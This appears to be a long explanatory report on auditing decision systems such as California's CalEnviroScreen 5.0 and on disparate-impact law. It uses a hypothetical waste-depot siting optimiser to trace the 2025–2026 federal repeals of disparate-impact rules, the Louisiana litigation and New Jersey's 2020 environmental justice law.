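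OEHHA spokesperson Amy Gilson said at the time that the agency was reviewing the recommendations and that any change would need scientific evaluation and public consultation, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California’s polluted communities could miss out on billions under state’s flawed system*. Two years later, version 5.0 uses the same formula as version 4.0. August and colleagues accept that simple methods make the tool sensitive to such choices, but argue that openness and public involvement help prevent misuse. In OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026), the agency told commenters who wanted different weights that this was "not feasible" for the new version. It will reconsider the weights when it studies climate data for version 6.0, starting in 2027.

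CalEPA has still kept a version of the main remedy. Its September 2026 designation covers tribal lands, the 2,259 tracts with the highest overall scores, nine more with very high pollution scores, and 436 that overlap substantially with tracts designated in 2022, according to OEHHA's *SB 535 Disadvantaged Communities*. About one in six of the designated tracts therefore qualifies because of an earlier designation. This protects places that have qualified before but doesn't help places that every version has missed.

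Small data changes can matter as much as the formula. Six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin dropped out of the top quarter between the January 2026 draft and the final version, CalMatters reports. State officials attributed such changes to newer data and corrections. Huynh told CalMatters that composite scores are for exploring data, not making decisions. Gilson replied that the approach follows recommendations from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

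### Comparing outcomes across groups

The simplest kind of audit compares what a system gives to different groups. The auditor needs the system's decisions and some way of telling who belongs to which group, but not the formula, so this is the easiest method to use on a company that won't cooperate.

Comparing designation rates by race doesn't account for differences in need. Suppose 60% of majority-Black tracts and 20% of mostly white tracts are badly polluted. A tool that designates 40% of the majority-Black tracts and 20% of the mostly white ones would miss at least a third of the polluted majority-Black tracts and might miss none of the polluted white ones, even though it appears to favour Black communities. The same kind of comparison would not have revealed the bias in the health-care score.

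### Testing the label against the true aim

An auditor can check the system's target against what the system is supposed to achieve. For the health-care score, researchers could compare predicted costs with diagnoses and blood tests. This requires an independent measure of the aim, which usually means access to records the system didn't use.

CalEnviroScreen is harder to test because no database records a neighbourhood's total burden. *A multivariate analysis of CalEnviroScreen* compared the environmental and socioeconomic indicators in version 3.0 with a separate measure of disease, based on hospital discharges. But people who can't easily get to a hospital have fewer discharges, so this measure could understate their illness, as medical costs did. In October 2017, the paper's search of the peer-reviewed literature found no independent evaluation of the tool, although the state was about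 to use it to allocate around $1bn a year.

To check the label, an auditor must also decide what the aim is. The carbon-market money pays for housing, transport and farming projects as well as cleaner air, and pollution may be a poor guide to where affordable housing is most needed. When Huynh and colleagues removed each of the four components in turn, between 7.4% and 16.9% of tracts changed designation. They suggest that a single score may not suit such varied spending.

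### Re-running the system with other choices

Most of the CalEnviroScreen audit consisted of re-running the tool with different choices. The tax researchers used a similar method when they simulated audits with other targets. An auditor needs the inputs, a working copy of the system and a defensible list of alternatives. The method shows which results depend on a judgement call, and who benefits from it.

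The number of tracts that change designation depends on which alternative versions of a tool an auditor tests. Testing another version can raise that number but never lower it, so an auditor who wanted to make a tool look arbitrary could keep adding bad versions. Huynh and colleagues reduced this risk by specifying their main alternative in advance. They think their estimate of 16.1% is probably too low because they left out many reasonable versions.

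An auditor who re-runs a system with different formulas also can't find errors in data that every version uses. After residents of Hunters Point, a neighbourhood beside a contaminated former shipyard in San Francisco, questioned their draft scores, OEHHA found that it had accidentally left out some diesel emissions and, because of a wrong address, had left a large producer of hazardous waste out of their tract.

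### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap between groups. (US discrimination law has its own test for these.) Such models can exist because two models with the same overall accuracy may be wrong about different people.

Suppose 50 poor and 50 better-off households need help, and a programme has 100 places. One model finds 35 of the poor households and 45 of the others, while another finds 40 of each. Both find 80 in total, so they are equally accurate, but the first misses 15 poor households and the second misses 10. A developer who tested only the first model would not know that an equally accurate model could avoid the gap between the two groups.

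To search for a better model, an auditor varies the inputs, weights and training method, then keeps the versions that are nearly as accurate and have a smaller gap between groups. The search needs the training data, information about group membership, a measure of accuracy and a decision about how much accuracy to give up. The system's owner can usually do it far more easily than an outsider.

When two groups differ in need, no search can find a model that selects both at the same rate without making mistakes. If 30 of 100 households in one group need help and 50 of 100 in another, a perfectly accurate model selects 30% of the first group and 50% of the second. Selecting both groups at the same rate, anywhere between 30% and 50%, takes at least 20 mistakes among the 200 households. A different definition of fairness, however, might not require equal rates.

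A search can also appear to succeed by luck. For example, 20 models might all have a true gap of 10 percentage points and be tested on 200 people from each group. If each model selects about half the people, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 5 points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will tend to show a gap close to zero, and the apparent improvement will vanish when the owner uses that model on new people. An auditor therefore has to test the chosen model on data not used in the search.

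Failing to find a better version of a model is weak evidence that none exists, because nobody can test every version. Including or excluding each of CalEnviroScreen's 23 indicators gives more than eight million versions, even before anyone adjusts a weight. A large machine-learning model has vastly more possible settings. An owner who reports finding no better alternative may have searched thoroughly or hardly at all, so an auditor needs a record of what the owner tried.

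The most serious limitation is that accuracy depends on the label. In the health-care case, a model trained on chronic conditions selected far more Black patients but was noticeably worse at identifying patients with high costs. If a hospital had searched only among models equally good at predicting cost, it might have excluded the best alternative. An auditor should therefore test the label before searching. CalEnviroScreen has no true score to predict, so "similar accuracy" has no clear meaning there.

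### What auditors can't see

Private systems are much harder to audit. Huynh and colleagues note that auditors often have only a system's outputs to work with, because the data and methods are secret. When a company uses an optimiser to choose a site, even the outputs are incomplete, because outsiders usually see only the chosen site. They can't tell whether a slightly more expensive site would have exposed fewer people, or what value the company put on harm.

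Auditors often lack data on race as well, and have to infer it from names and addresses, as the tax researchers did. Suppose 100 taxpayers each have a 50% probability of being Black, and 50 of them are. If the tax agency audits two of those 50 and one of the others, the true audit rates are 4% and 2%. An auditor checking the agency for bias who counts each person as half Black would assign 1.5 audits to each group and get 3% for both, missing the gap. Auditors need to infer race when a system treats neighbours differently, but census figures on a tract's racial makeup are enough for a hazard that affects the whole tract equally.

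Income is harder still, because names are weak evidence of it and neighbourhood averages can hide poor households. For example, a tract might have 1,000 households, 400 of them poor. If 1,000 more move into new homes and 50 of those are poor, the poverty rate falls from 40% to 22.5%, although the tract has more poor households than before and its air is no cleaner. Something similar may have happened in one Hunters Point tract, whose population doubled between versions 4.0 and 5.0. OEHHA thinks wealthier newcomers probably lowered the tract's population score, and acknowledges that conditions may not have improved for long-standing residents.

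Using smaller areas might help. Huynh and colleagues replaced most of the socioeconomic data with figures for block groups, which are smaller than tracts, and only 1.9% of tracts changed designation. But they averaged the figures for each tract before scoring it, so the test could not reveal a poor block group inside a richer tract.

Official data sometimes miss people altogether. One Cool Earth (2026) told CalEPA that school records in its area show three to six times as much disadvantage as the census survey that CalEnviroScreen relies on. The two sources cover different people, so the comparison is rough. But the group is right that a survey's published margin of error accounts only for random sampling error, not for households that the survey never reaches, such as seasonal workers or people who speak neither English nor Spanish.

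The tool also omits hazards that California doesn't measure statewide. Some of San Francisco's poorest residents live in single-room hotels where poor ventilation traps dust and mould, as Inside Climate News' *State Vulnerability Metric Overlooks San Francisco Neighborhoods* reports. According to Huynh, the city has data on indoor air but the state as a whole doesn't, so CalEnviroScreen has no indicator for it.

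An audit can also be incomplete if it covers only the system's official purpose. OEHHA says it can't track every use of CalEnviroScreen. One local grant programme gave preference to neighbourhoods in the top 30% of scores and helped pay for 300 air purifiers in San Francisco. A tract that drops in the rankings could lose that kind of help even if its share of the carbon-market money stays the same. The audit by Huynh and colleagues tracked funding to neighbourhoods but not its effects on the people who lived there.

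### Audits that follow environmental justice

Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, argue that an audit should cover the society and the natural environment around an algorithm as well as its data and code. They focus on what they call couplings, the ways society, the environment and technology affect each other. For example, technology is coupled to the environment through a data centre's demand for power and water, and to society when people change their behaviour in response to an algorithm. Either coupling can cause harm that a comparison of the algorithm's outputs would miss.

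Rakova and Dobbe recommend that auditors accept a broader range of evidence and open up the results, that people harmed by a system have a meaningful way to get redress, and that auditors assess the effects in particular places and through the relationships there. They turn these recommendations into questions for developers, officials and communities instead of a numerical test. Questions suit harms that nobody has measured yet, but they make the results of different audits harder to compare.

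Better audit questions won't help unless organisations have to answer them. Rakova and Dobbe cite a survey of 189 people who lead audits of algorithms or do closely related work. Respondents' biggest difficulties were getting organisations to agree to an audit and having no power to enforce the findings. Some European governments have set up public registers of algorithms, but these may not solve the problem. Rakova and Dobbe cite research that found one register left out too much of the social and political context to show an algorithm's real effects.

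California has followed some of this advice. OEHHA worked with eight community organisations on version 5.0 before releasing a draft, and residents' comments led it to correct data that a purely statistical audit would have accepted. The agency also added a warning to its map for tracts whose scores have changed sharply, including the one in Hunters Point. But residents could get errors in the data corrected much more easily than they could get the formula changed, and those who asked for different weights will have to wait for version 6.0.

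## Disparate-impact law in the United States

An audit can show that a system exposes one group to more risk than another, but the people affected can force a change only if the difference is unlawful. US discrimination law offers two main theories. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination on a protected ground, such as race. Disparate impact covers neutral rules that burden a protected group more and are not adequately justified. Disparate impact looks like the better fit for an optimiser, because claimants don't have to prove that cost-minimising software had a motive. Since April 2025, however, the federal government has been deleting disparate impact from the rules that came closest to covering where hazards are placed.

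The court cases below show what a challenger would have to prove about an optimising AI system, although they all concern decisions made by people.

### The test

Disparate-impact theory comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements kept out far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful whether or not the company had meant to exclude anyone.

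Courts and agencies later turned the idea into a test with three steps.

| Step | Who must prove it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The person complaining | A particular policy causes a significantly greater harm to a protected group |
| Justification | The defendant | The policy serves a legitimate goal |
| Less discriminatory alternative | Usually the person complaining | Another policy would serve the goal with a smaller disparity |

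The details of the standard vary between housing, employment and other fields. Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP) stresses in its tracker of the recent changes that the standard doesn't forbid every unequal effect. A complaint generally needs extensive statistical evidence, and it still fails if the policy has a legitimate goal that nothing less harmful would achieve.

### Proving intent

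Without a disparate-impact rule, residents have to prove that someone meant to discriminate. *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) set out how to prove this. Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago, had refused to rezone 15 acres for subsidised housing intended to be racially integrated. The refusal affected Black families more, but the Supreme Court held that unequal impact alone does not violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

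A plaintiff need not prove that race was the only reason for a decision. The Court listed kinds of evidence that can show race played a part, including the size of the impact, the history behind the decision, the events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure, and what officials said at the time. The village had zoned the land for detached houses since 1959 and had followed its usual procedure, so the developer lost the constitutional claim.

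Two years later, in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney*, the Court added that knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. To intend the effect, a decision-maker must have acted at least partly "because of" it, not merely "in spite of" it. This makes an ordinary cost objective very hard to challenge, because a company could know that its optimiser keeps choosing Black neighbourhoods and reply, perhaps truthfully, that it only wanted cheap land.

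In *Bean v. Southwestern Waste Management* (1979), Black homeowners in Houston sued to stop a landfill that had a state permit. Robert Bullard mapped the city's waste sites for the lawsuit. Judge Gabrielle McDonald wrote that it made no sense to put a landfill so close to a high school that had no air conditioning. But she refused to block it, because the homeowners had not shown that they were likely to prove purposeful discrimination. They eventually lost the case.

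The statistics weakened the plaintiffs' case, because 58.8% of the sites with state permits were in census tracts where minorities had made up a quarter of the population or less when the site opened. Bullard's published count supported the opposite conclusion, but it covered a different set of sites. The court counted by tract, a method that Mohai and Saha later showed can miss most of the people living beside a facility. Nobody knows whether counting by distance would have changed the result, but the choice of unit could affect court rulings as well as research findings.

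### Title VI and the Camden cement plant

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. It applies to state environmental agencies that take federal grants, and so to the permits they issue. It does not cover a private company that receives no federal money, though the company may need a permit from an agency that is covered.

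Federal agencies used regulations to address unintended effects, which the Act doesn't mention. The first model rules date from December 1964, according to the Department of Justice (2025), and amendments in 1973 extended the language about effects to the choice of sites for facilities. The EPA's own version barred grant recipients from choosing a site with the purpose or effect of discriminating.

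In 2001 those rules briefly stopped a cement company's grinding plant in Camden, New Jersey. Residents of Waterfront South, a mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhood, sued over the plant's state permit. The area already had a sewage works, a rubbish incinerator and contaminated land. State officials had checked that the plant would meet the federal limit on particle pollution and considered that sufficient. On 19 April, in *South Camden Citizens in Action v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*, Judge Stephen Orlofsky ruled that the state also had to consider whether the permit would burden residents unequally by race.

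A pollution limit is a constraint, so it gives no reason to prefer one neighbourhood over another when both would meet it. Orlofsky's ruling would have required the state to examine the choice between such neighbourhoods. The EPA had taken a narrower view in 1998, when it rejected a complaint about a proposed steel mill near Flint, Michigan, because the mill would meet the relevant air standard.

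Five days after the Camden ruling, the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval*, a case about Alabama giving driving tests only in English. The Court held, by five votes to four, that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. Orlofsky then allowed the Camden residents to rely on a different civil-rights statute, but an appeals court reversed him that December.

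The regulations were already weak in practice before the recent repeals. After *Sandoval*, they worked only if a federal agency chose to enforce them, and agencies seldom did. The Department of Justice describes its enforcement since then as "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of every kind in the financial years 2020 to 2024, and made about 21,600 awards over roughly the same period. The US Commission on Civil Rights reported in 2016 that the EPA had never made a formal finding of discrimination.

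### Housing and the demand for a causal link

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers both public and private bodies, and individuals can sue under it. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The case was about the siting of low-income housing, which Texas had concentrated in minority areas through the way it approved tax credits. In Dallas, more than 92% of the subsidised homes were in census tracts where white residents were a minority.

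The Court also made disparate-impact claims harder to win. Besides showing a statistical gap, a challenger must identify a policy and show a robust causal link between the two. The majority warned that a private developer's one-time decision about where to build may not be a policy. When the case went back to the trial court, the Inclusive Communities Project lost because it had not shown which policy caused the pattern.

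The Fair Housing Act is also poorly suited to challenging most hazards. It covers the sale, rental and financing of homes and related services, and a landfill next door lowers a home's value without making the home unavailable. In *Jersey Heights Neighborhood Association v. Glendening* (1999), a federal appeals court gave similar reasons for rejecting a claim under the Act over a highway planned beside a Black neighbourhood in Maryland.

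### A siting optimiser on trial

In a hypothetical case, a county waste authority with federal grants uses an optimiser to choose sites for rubbish depots. The county has 500,000 residents, of whom 30% are Black and 12% are poor. The optimiser minimises total cost, including the expected cost of lawsuits and delays, and picks site A.

| Site | Land, building and transport | Lawsuits and delays | Total cost | People within a mile | Black share | Poverty rate |
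|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $19.5m | $0.5m | $20.0m | 8,000 | 75% | 30% |
| B | $18.9m | $1.5m | $20.4m | 8,000 | 30% | 12% |
| C | $19.1m | $1.0m | $20.1m | 8,000 | 30% | 45% |

The disparity is easy to show. Site A would expose 6,000 of the county's 150,000 Black residents (4%) and 2,000 of its 350,000 other residents (about 0.6%), so a Black resident would be seven times as likely as another resident to live near the depot.

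Causation is usually harder to show, but here the residents can remove one cost at a time and run the optimiser again. A committee's reasons are seldom so easy to separate. Without the lawsuit estimate, B becomes the cheapest site, at $18.9m, and the racial gap disappears. That ties the disparity to one line of the objective, a more specific link than the Inclusive Communities Project established. If the authority used the same objective for every depot, it would also struggle to call its choice a one-off, because a written formula applied repeatedly looks very much like a policy.

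The same experiment could also help the authority. If the city's zoning map allowed depots only beside Black neighbourhoods, no change to the objective would close the gap. The authority would argue that the zoning caused the gap, and residents might have to challenge the city instead.

The authority starts with a strong justification, because saving public money is a legitimate goal and land and transport are real costs. The lawsuit estimate is harder to defend. Lawsuits are a real cost too, but the estimate may be low at site A because residents there can't afford lawyers, and a court might not accept that as a reason to expose them to risk. But a court might accept it, since businesses routinely plan around legal costs.

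 That part of the case could go either way.

Whether B counts as an alternative then depends on how the court defines the authority's goal. If the goal is the lowest possible cost, no alternative can serve it as well as A, because the optimiser has already found that A is cheapest. If the goal is an affordable depot, B serves it for 2% more. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has written both approaches into its Fair Housing Act rules. Under the 2013 rule, an alternative had to serve the defendant's interest with a less discriminatory effect. Under the 2020 rule, it had to be equally effective without materially greater costs. A court in Massachusetts suspended the 2020 rule before it took effect, and HUD restored the earlier approach in 2023 (HUD, 2026).

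Even under the stricter wording, the residents could reply that cost estimates for building projects are rarely exact. If these estimates are accurate only to within 5%, or about $1m, the authority can't tell whether A or B is cheaper, and the saving it relies on may not exist.

Computing the alternatives takes little work for anyone who has the model, as it did for the researchers who rebuilt CalEnviroScreen. Residents don't have the authority's model. They could demand it once a lawsuit was under way, but since *Sandoval* they can't bring a disparate-impact lawsuit under Title VI. The law also gives the authority a reason not to look for alternatives, because finding site B and then building at A would create evidence against it.

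The test's largest gap is that poverty is not a protected ground, as site C shows. An authority that wanted to remove the racial disparity at the lowest cost would choose C over B and save $0.3m. The number of poor people within a mile would rise from 2,400 at site A to 3,600, and disparate-impact law would not prohibit the choice. The Supreme Court declined to give poorer people special constitutional protection in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), a case about school funding. The gap matters a great deal for factory emissions, which follow low income more consistently, and less for hazardous waste sites, where the evidence of an independent racial pattern is fairly strong.

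### The repeals

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give enforcement a low priority and the Attorney General to start repealing the Title VI regulations.

The Department of Justice acted first, with a rule of 10 December 2025 that deleted the general ban on grant recipients using methods that have the effect of discriminating. The rule also removed "or effect" from both places it appeared in the clause on choosing sites, though recipients still may not choose a site for the purpose of discriminating. The department took no public comments, relying on an exception for rules about grants and contracts.

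Other departments followed. The Commerce Department's rule, in the Federal Register (2026), adopts the Justice Department's reasoning. The Department of Transportation (2026) repealed its provisions in June, which matters for siting because the department funds roads. National Law Review's *Title VI Shift* (2026) covers the Labor Department's repeal. The Department of Health and Human Services (2026) announced its own in July, and that rule took effect immediately, without public comment, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. Harvard EELP also lists repeals at the Interior and Agriculture departments.

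| Body | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Final | 10 December 2025 |
| Commerce | Final | 16 April 2026 |
| Transportation | Final | 11 June 2026 |
| Labor | Final | 2 July 2026 |
| Health and Human Services | Final | 24 July 2026 |
| Education | Final | 24 July 2026 |
| HUD, Fair Housing Act rule | Proposed | 14 January 2026 |
| HUD, Title VI rule | Proposed | 10 August 2026 |
| EPA | Sent for White House review | 11 August 2026 |

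In January HUD proposed to remove its disparate-impact test under the Fair Housing Act and leave the courts to decide how such claims should work. In August HUD (2026) also proposed to change its Title VI rules, including a clause on choosing "the site or location" of housing and other facilities. As at the Justice Department, the change would delete "or effect" in two places. A city that used HUD money to build on the cheapest land would then breach the clause only if it had meant to discriminate.

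The EPA's rule matters most for pollution. Bogardus (2026) reports in *EPA to trim environmental justice rules* that the agency sent the White House a draft that would rescind parts of its nondiscrimination regulations.

In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to end disparate-impact liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and opponents have sued over its credit rule. Discrimination by lenders has helped to keep some minority families in polluted areas, though lending rules do not directly affect where a company puts a landfill.

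### The Louisiana case

A lawsuit by Louisiana could have a more lasting effect than any of these repeals. The state sued the EPA and the Justice Department in May 2023, arguing that their disparate-impact rules were unlawful. At the time, the EPA under the Biden administration was investigating Louisiana over health risks to Black residents of an industrial corridor nicknamed Cancer Alley. The agency closed the investigation after objections from Republican officials.

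Judge James Cain largely agreed. According to EPA (2025), his January 2024 ruling relied partly on the principle that Congress must clearly state any conditions it attaches to federal money. In August 2024 he made his order permanent. The *Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, 2024) bars the two agencies from enforcing the rules against "any entity in the State of Louisiana". Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed the ruling, warns in *Louisiana Federal Court Permanently Stops Title VI Protections Statewide* that it affects sewage, drinking water and health services as well as industrial permits.

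Cain could also have vacated the rules, which would have voided them for everyone. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Quashes EPA Civil Rights Regulations for Louisiana* (2024), he thought they were illegal anywhere in the country but held off on a nationwide remedy. Louisiana asked him to reconsider that September, arguing in part that Michigan's agreement to analyse cumulative pollution put Louisiana at a disadvantage in competing for grants.

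The case was back in the news in September 2026, but *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (Dickerson, 2026) does not make clear whether the judge has now vacated the rules. The title means that the rules are void, while the summary describes a permanent bar on enforcing them against Louisiana entities, which is roughly what the 2024 judgment had already done.

The difference has little immediate effect, since the Justice Department has repealed its rules and the EPA plans to repeal its own. It could matter a lot under a later administration, which could reverse a repeal by issuing another rule but would find that much harder if courts had held that Title VI doesn't permit such rules. A ruling from an appeals court or the Supreme Court would be a bigger obstacle than one district judge's opinion, which doesn't bind other courts.

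### The government's reasons and the replies

The government's best argument comes from the text of Title VI. In *Sandoval*, the Supreme Court said that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the regulations forbid conduct that the statute permits. The Justice Department concludes that an agency told to "effectuate" a ban on intentional discrimination can't use that power to ban something much broader.

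Defenders of the regulations point out that *Sandoval* assumed they were valid and decided only who could enforce them. In *Guardians Association v. Civil Service Commission* (1983), most of the justices had accepted, in separate opinions, that agencies could write such rules. Cain held that *Guardians* does not settle whether the regulations are valid, because the Court had not considered whether Title VI met the requirement that funding conditions be clear. The Supreme Court has never directly decided the question.

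The Justice Department also relies on *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under that decision, each statute has a single best meaning, which the department says is the one in *Sandoval*. But courts owe no deference to the department's new reading either. The Court also said in *Loper Bright* that an interpretation dating from around the time of a statute can be especially useful, which could support disparate-impact rules, since the first appeared five months after the Civil Rights Act.

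The constitutional argument is that liability for unequal results pushes organisations to take race into account, because they must check outcomes by race and may then change a decision to even them out. The department compares this to the racial preferences the Supreme Court struck down in university admissions in 2023. The argument has some merit. If the waste authority gave its optimiser a target for the racial makeup of each site, it would be allocating a burden by race, and a court would probably be very sceptical.

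But the authority could fix the problem without doing that. Deleting the lawsuit estimate moves the depot from A to B without adding racial data to the objective, and the authority would use race only to check the result. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Inclusive Communities*, where it upheld disparate-impact claims and told courts to favour race-neutral remedies. A weight on harm to poor residents would raise even less constitutional difficulty because the law does not treat income like race, which is also why poor residents have so little protection.

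The government's description of the test is less convincing. In its announcement, the Department of Education said that the old provisions let demographic data alone establish a violation. That omits the defendant's chance to justify the policy, and in *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court had expressly rejected liability based on a racial imbalance alone. The complaint that organisations can't know in advance whether they are breaking the law is fairer, because so much depends on how a goal is worded.

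The Justice Department says people can still use unequal outcomes as evidence of intent, and it has kept a rule that grant recipients should have racial data available. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program replies that claims based on intent may not cover well-meant policies whose effects stem from earlier discrimination. Zoning is an example, because the operator of an optimiser that follows an old zoning map would have no discriminatory purpose.

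### What survives

An executive order can't repeal a statute. Disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act because the Supreme Court has read the Act to allow them, and in employment because Congress wrote the test into law in 1991. HUD says its January proposal would not affect anyone's rights. But federal agencies have orders not to prioritize these cases, so private plaintiffs will have to bring most of them and pay for the statistical evidence.

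Residents near a proposed hazard can still sue a public body for intentional discrimination, under Title VI or the Constitution. They would need the kind of evidence listed in *Arlington Heights*. With an optimiser, that might include emails about why someone added a variable, a site that moved after a late change to the weights, or a decision to override the software only when it selected a white neighbourhood. A record of every version of the model would make such evidence much easier to find.

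Some states offer more protection than federal law. California forbids discrimination in programmes that the state runs or funds. Its regulations extend the ban to unintended effects, and residents can sue to enforce it. Illinois passed a law in 2003 that lets people sue state and local government over methods that have a discriminatory effect, which restored much of the right to sue that *Sandoval* had removed. These laws mostly bind public bodies, so they would apply more easily to a county's siting software or a state permit than to a private company's search for land.

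The future of state disparate-impact laws is also uncertain. Executive Order 14281 directed the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides them, and to act if it does. State siting laws based directly on pollution burdens, such as New Jersey's, are less exposed to this threat because they don't depend on proving a racial disparity.

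## New Jersey's environmental justice law and other rules that count burdens directly

Under a 2020 New Jersey law, the permit for a new incinerator depends partly on how much pollution and hardship the area already has. Residents who want to stop the incinerator don't have to prove that race influenced the choice of site, or that a company's policy caused a racial gap. The law doesn't mention AI, but it would apply in the same way whether an optimiser or a committee chose the site.

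### Which facilities and which places

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *In the Matter of the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's ... "Environmental Justice Rules"* (2026) lists the eight types of facility the law covers: major sources of air pollution, waste incinerators, sludge plants, very large sewage works, waste transfer stations and large recycling plants, scrap metal yards, landfills, and medical waste incinerators. Data centres aren't on the list, though one that burned enough gas on site could count as a major source of air pollution.

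A company comes under the law when it wants to build or expand one of these facilities, or renew a major source's air permit, in an "overburdened community". This means a census block group, an area smaller than a tract, that meets at least one of these conditions:

- At least 35% of households have low incomes, defined as no more than twice the federal poverty threshold.
- At least 40% of residents belong to a minority or a state-recognised tribe.
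- At least 40% of households have limited English.

*EJMAP* (2022), the New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection's technical guidance to its mapping tool, confirms that a block group needs to meet only one of the law's conditions to count as an "overburdened community". A poor block group where everyone is white qualifies on income alone, whereas federal disparate-impact law has never offered protection on that basis. A prosperous suburb where most residents are Asian also qualifies. The state applies the label before anyone has measured the burdens on the community.

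### Counting the burdens

Under rules that took effect in April 2023, NJDEP measures burdens using 26 "stressors" in every block group. Most are sources or signs of pollution, such as ozone, lorry traffic and contaminated land, but the list also includes unemployment, education and a lack of trees.

For each stressor, NJDEP finds the median among block groups that are not overburdened communities, once for the county and once for the whole state, and uses whichever is lower. A community above that figure scores one for the stressor, and any other community scores zero. NJDEP adds up the ones, then compares the total with the median total in the same way. These were the figures for four counties in 2022:

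| County | Median total, county | Median total, state | Total a community must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| Morris | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Essex, which includes Newark | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Hudson | 17 | 13 | 13 |

Using the lower of the county and state medians makes a large difference. If NJDEP used only the county median, a community in heavily industrial Hudson County would need 18 stressors to count as worse off, instead of 14. If it used only the state median, a community in Ocean County would need 14 instead of 11. NJDEP updated the underlying data in March 2026, so the current thresholds may differ.

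### When the state must refuse

NJDEP must refuse a new facility that would cause or add to a cumulative burden higher than the comparison figure, unless the company shows that its pollution controls would prevent this. The company must first publish an impact statement and hold a hearing in the community. According to NJDEP's overview of the procedure, *Environmental Justice Law*, the public then has at least 60 days to comment, and the department takes at least 45 more days to review the case.

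The only exception is for a new facility that serves a "compelling public interest". Under the rules, the facility must mainly serve an essential environmental, health or safety need of local residents, and there must be no other reasonable way to meet that need. Jobs and tax revenue don't count as a compelling public interest.

The law is less strict for existing facilities. NJDEP can attach conditions when a facility expands or renews its air permit, but can't use this law to refuse the application. The conditions can still be expensive. A major air polluter that wants to expand must rank the available pollution controls by effectiveness and install the best one. Antzoulis (2026), in *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*, explains that the company can rule out a technology for technical, environmental or energy reasons, but not because of its cost, although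 the state's ordinary standard would allow that.

### Decisions so far

The best-known decision concerns a gas-fired backup power plant in the Ironbound, a heavily industrial part of Newark that already has three power plants. The operator of the Passaic Valley sewage works wants the plant because the works lost power during Superstorm Sandy in 2012 and released hundreds of millions of gallons of raw sewage. NJDEP approved the plant in July 2024 with 11 special conditions, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Environmental Justice Is Here to Stay in New Jersey*.

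NJDEP decided the case under an interim order that "lacked the teeth of the law", according to Inside Climate News' *With NJ's Tough New Environmental Justice Law in Place*, so the decision did not test the duty to refuse. It would have been a hard test, because preventing another sewage spill is plausibly an essential local need, and the argument might have been about whether cleaner backup power was reasonably available. Inside Climate News' *The Fight Over New Jersey's Tough Environmental Justice Law Is Now in the Courts* reports that community groups and the city have sued, and that two judges had halted construction by March 2026.

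Under the full rules, the energy company Calpine applied to renew the permit for its Sherman Avenue power plant in Vineland. Calpine said in its impact statement that battery storage wasn't feasible there. Ramanan (2025), in *Comments on Calpine Sherman Avenue Energy Center Permit Renewal*, argued on behalf of the non-profit Clean Energy Group that it was technically and financially feasible. The hearing process forced Calpine to defend its claim in public, but because this is a renewal, NJDEP can at most impose conditions under the law.

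Counting refusals wouldn't fully measure the law's effect anyway, because some companies may look at the state's map and never apply.

### The court challenge

A scrap recyclers' association and a construction union's labour-management group challenged the 2023 rules, arguing that NJDEP had gone beyond the law and that parts of the rules were vague or arbitrary. The Appellate Division rejected every argument on 5 January 2026. In July the state's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

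Antzoulis says the Supreme Court will consider four aspects of the rules: their application to uninhabited block groups next to an overburdened community, the definition of a "new" facility, the pollution-control standard set without regard to cost, and the way NJDEP issued its mapping tool and guidance. NJDEP treats a plant that has operated for decades without a required permit as new, which means it can refuse the plant a permit. The court is not reviewing the income threshold or the exclusion of economic benefits. As of September 2026, the rules remained in force during the appeal.

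### A siting optimiser in New Jersey

Suppose the county waste authority that used an optimiser to place a rubbish depot is in New Jersey. The law would cover the depot because it is a waste transfer station. The table adds a fourth site, D, and is based on the assumptions that the comparison figure is 13 stressors and that a depot would worsen diesel pollution at any site.

| Site | Total cost | Low-income households | Minority share | Stressors above the median | New depot |
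|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20.0m | 55% | 75% | 16 | Refused |
| B | $20.4m | 28% | 30% | 9 | Allowed |
| C | $20.1m | 70% | 30% | 15 | Refused |
| D | $20.2m | 34% | 38% | 18 | Allowed |

Without the law, the optimiser picks A. The law removes A and C from the options, regardless of what the software minimises or what its owner intended. C is the poor site that disparate-impact law would have left unprotected, and it qualifies under this law on income alone. NJDEP only has to examine the proposed site, so it doesn't need to see the model or work out which cost produced the result. If D didn't exist, the authority would build at B and pay 2% more than at A.

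But D does exist, and the optimiser would choose it. D has the most stressors of the four, but the law doesn't apply because D falls one percentage point short of the income threshold and two short of the minority threshold. An optimiser that treats the thresholds as constraints will choose places like D whenever they are cheap.

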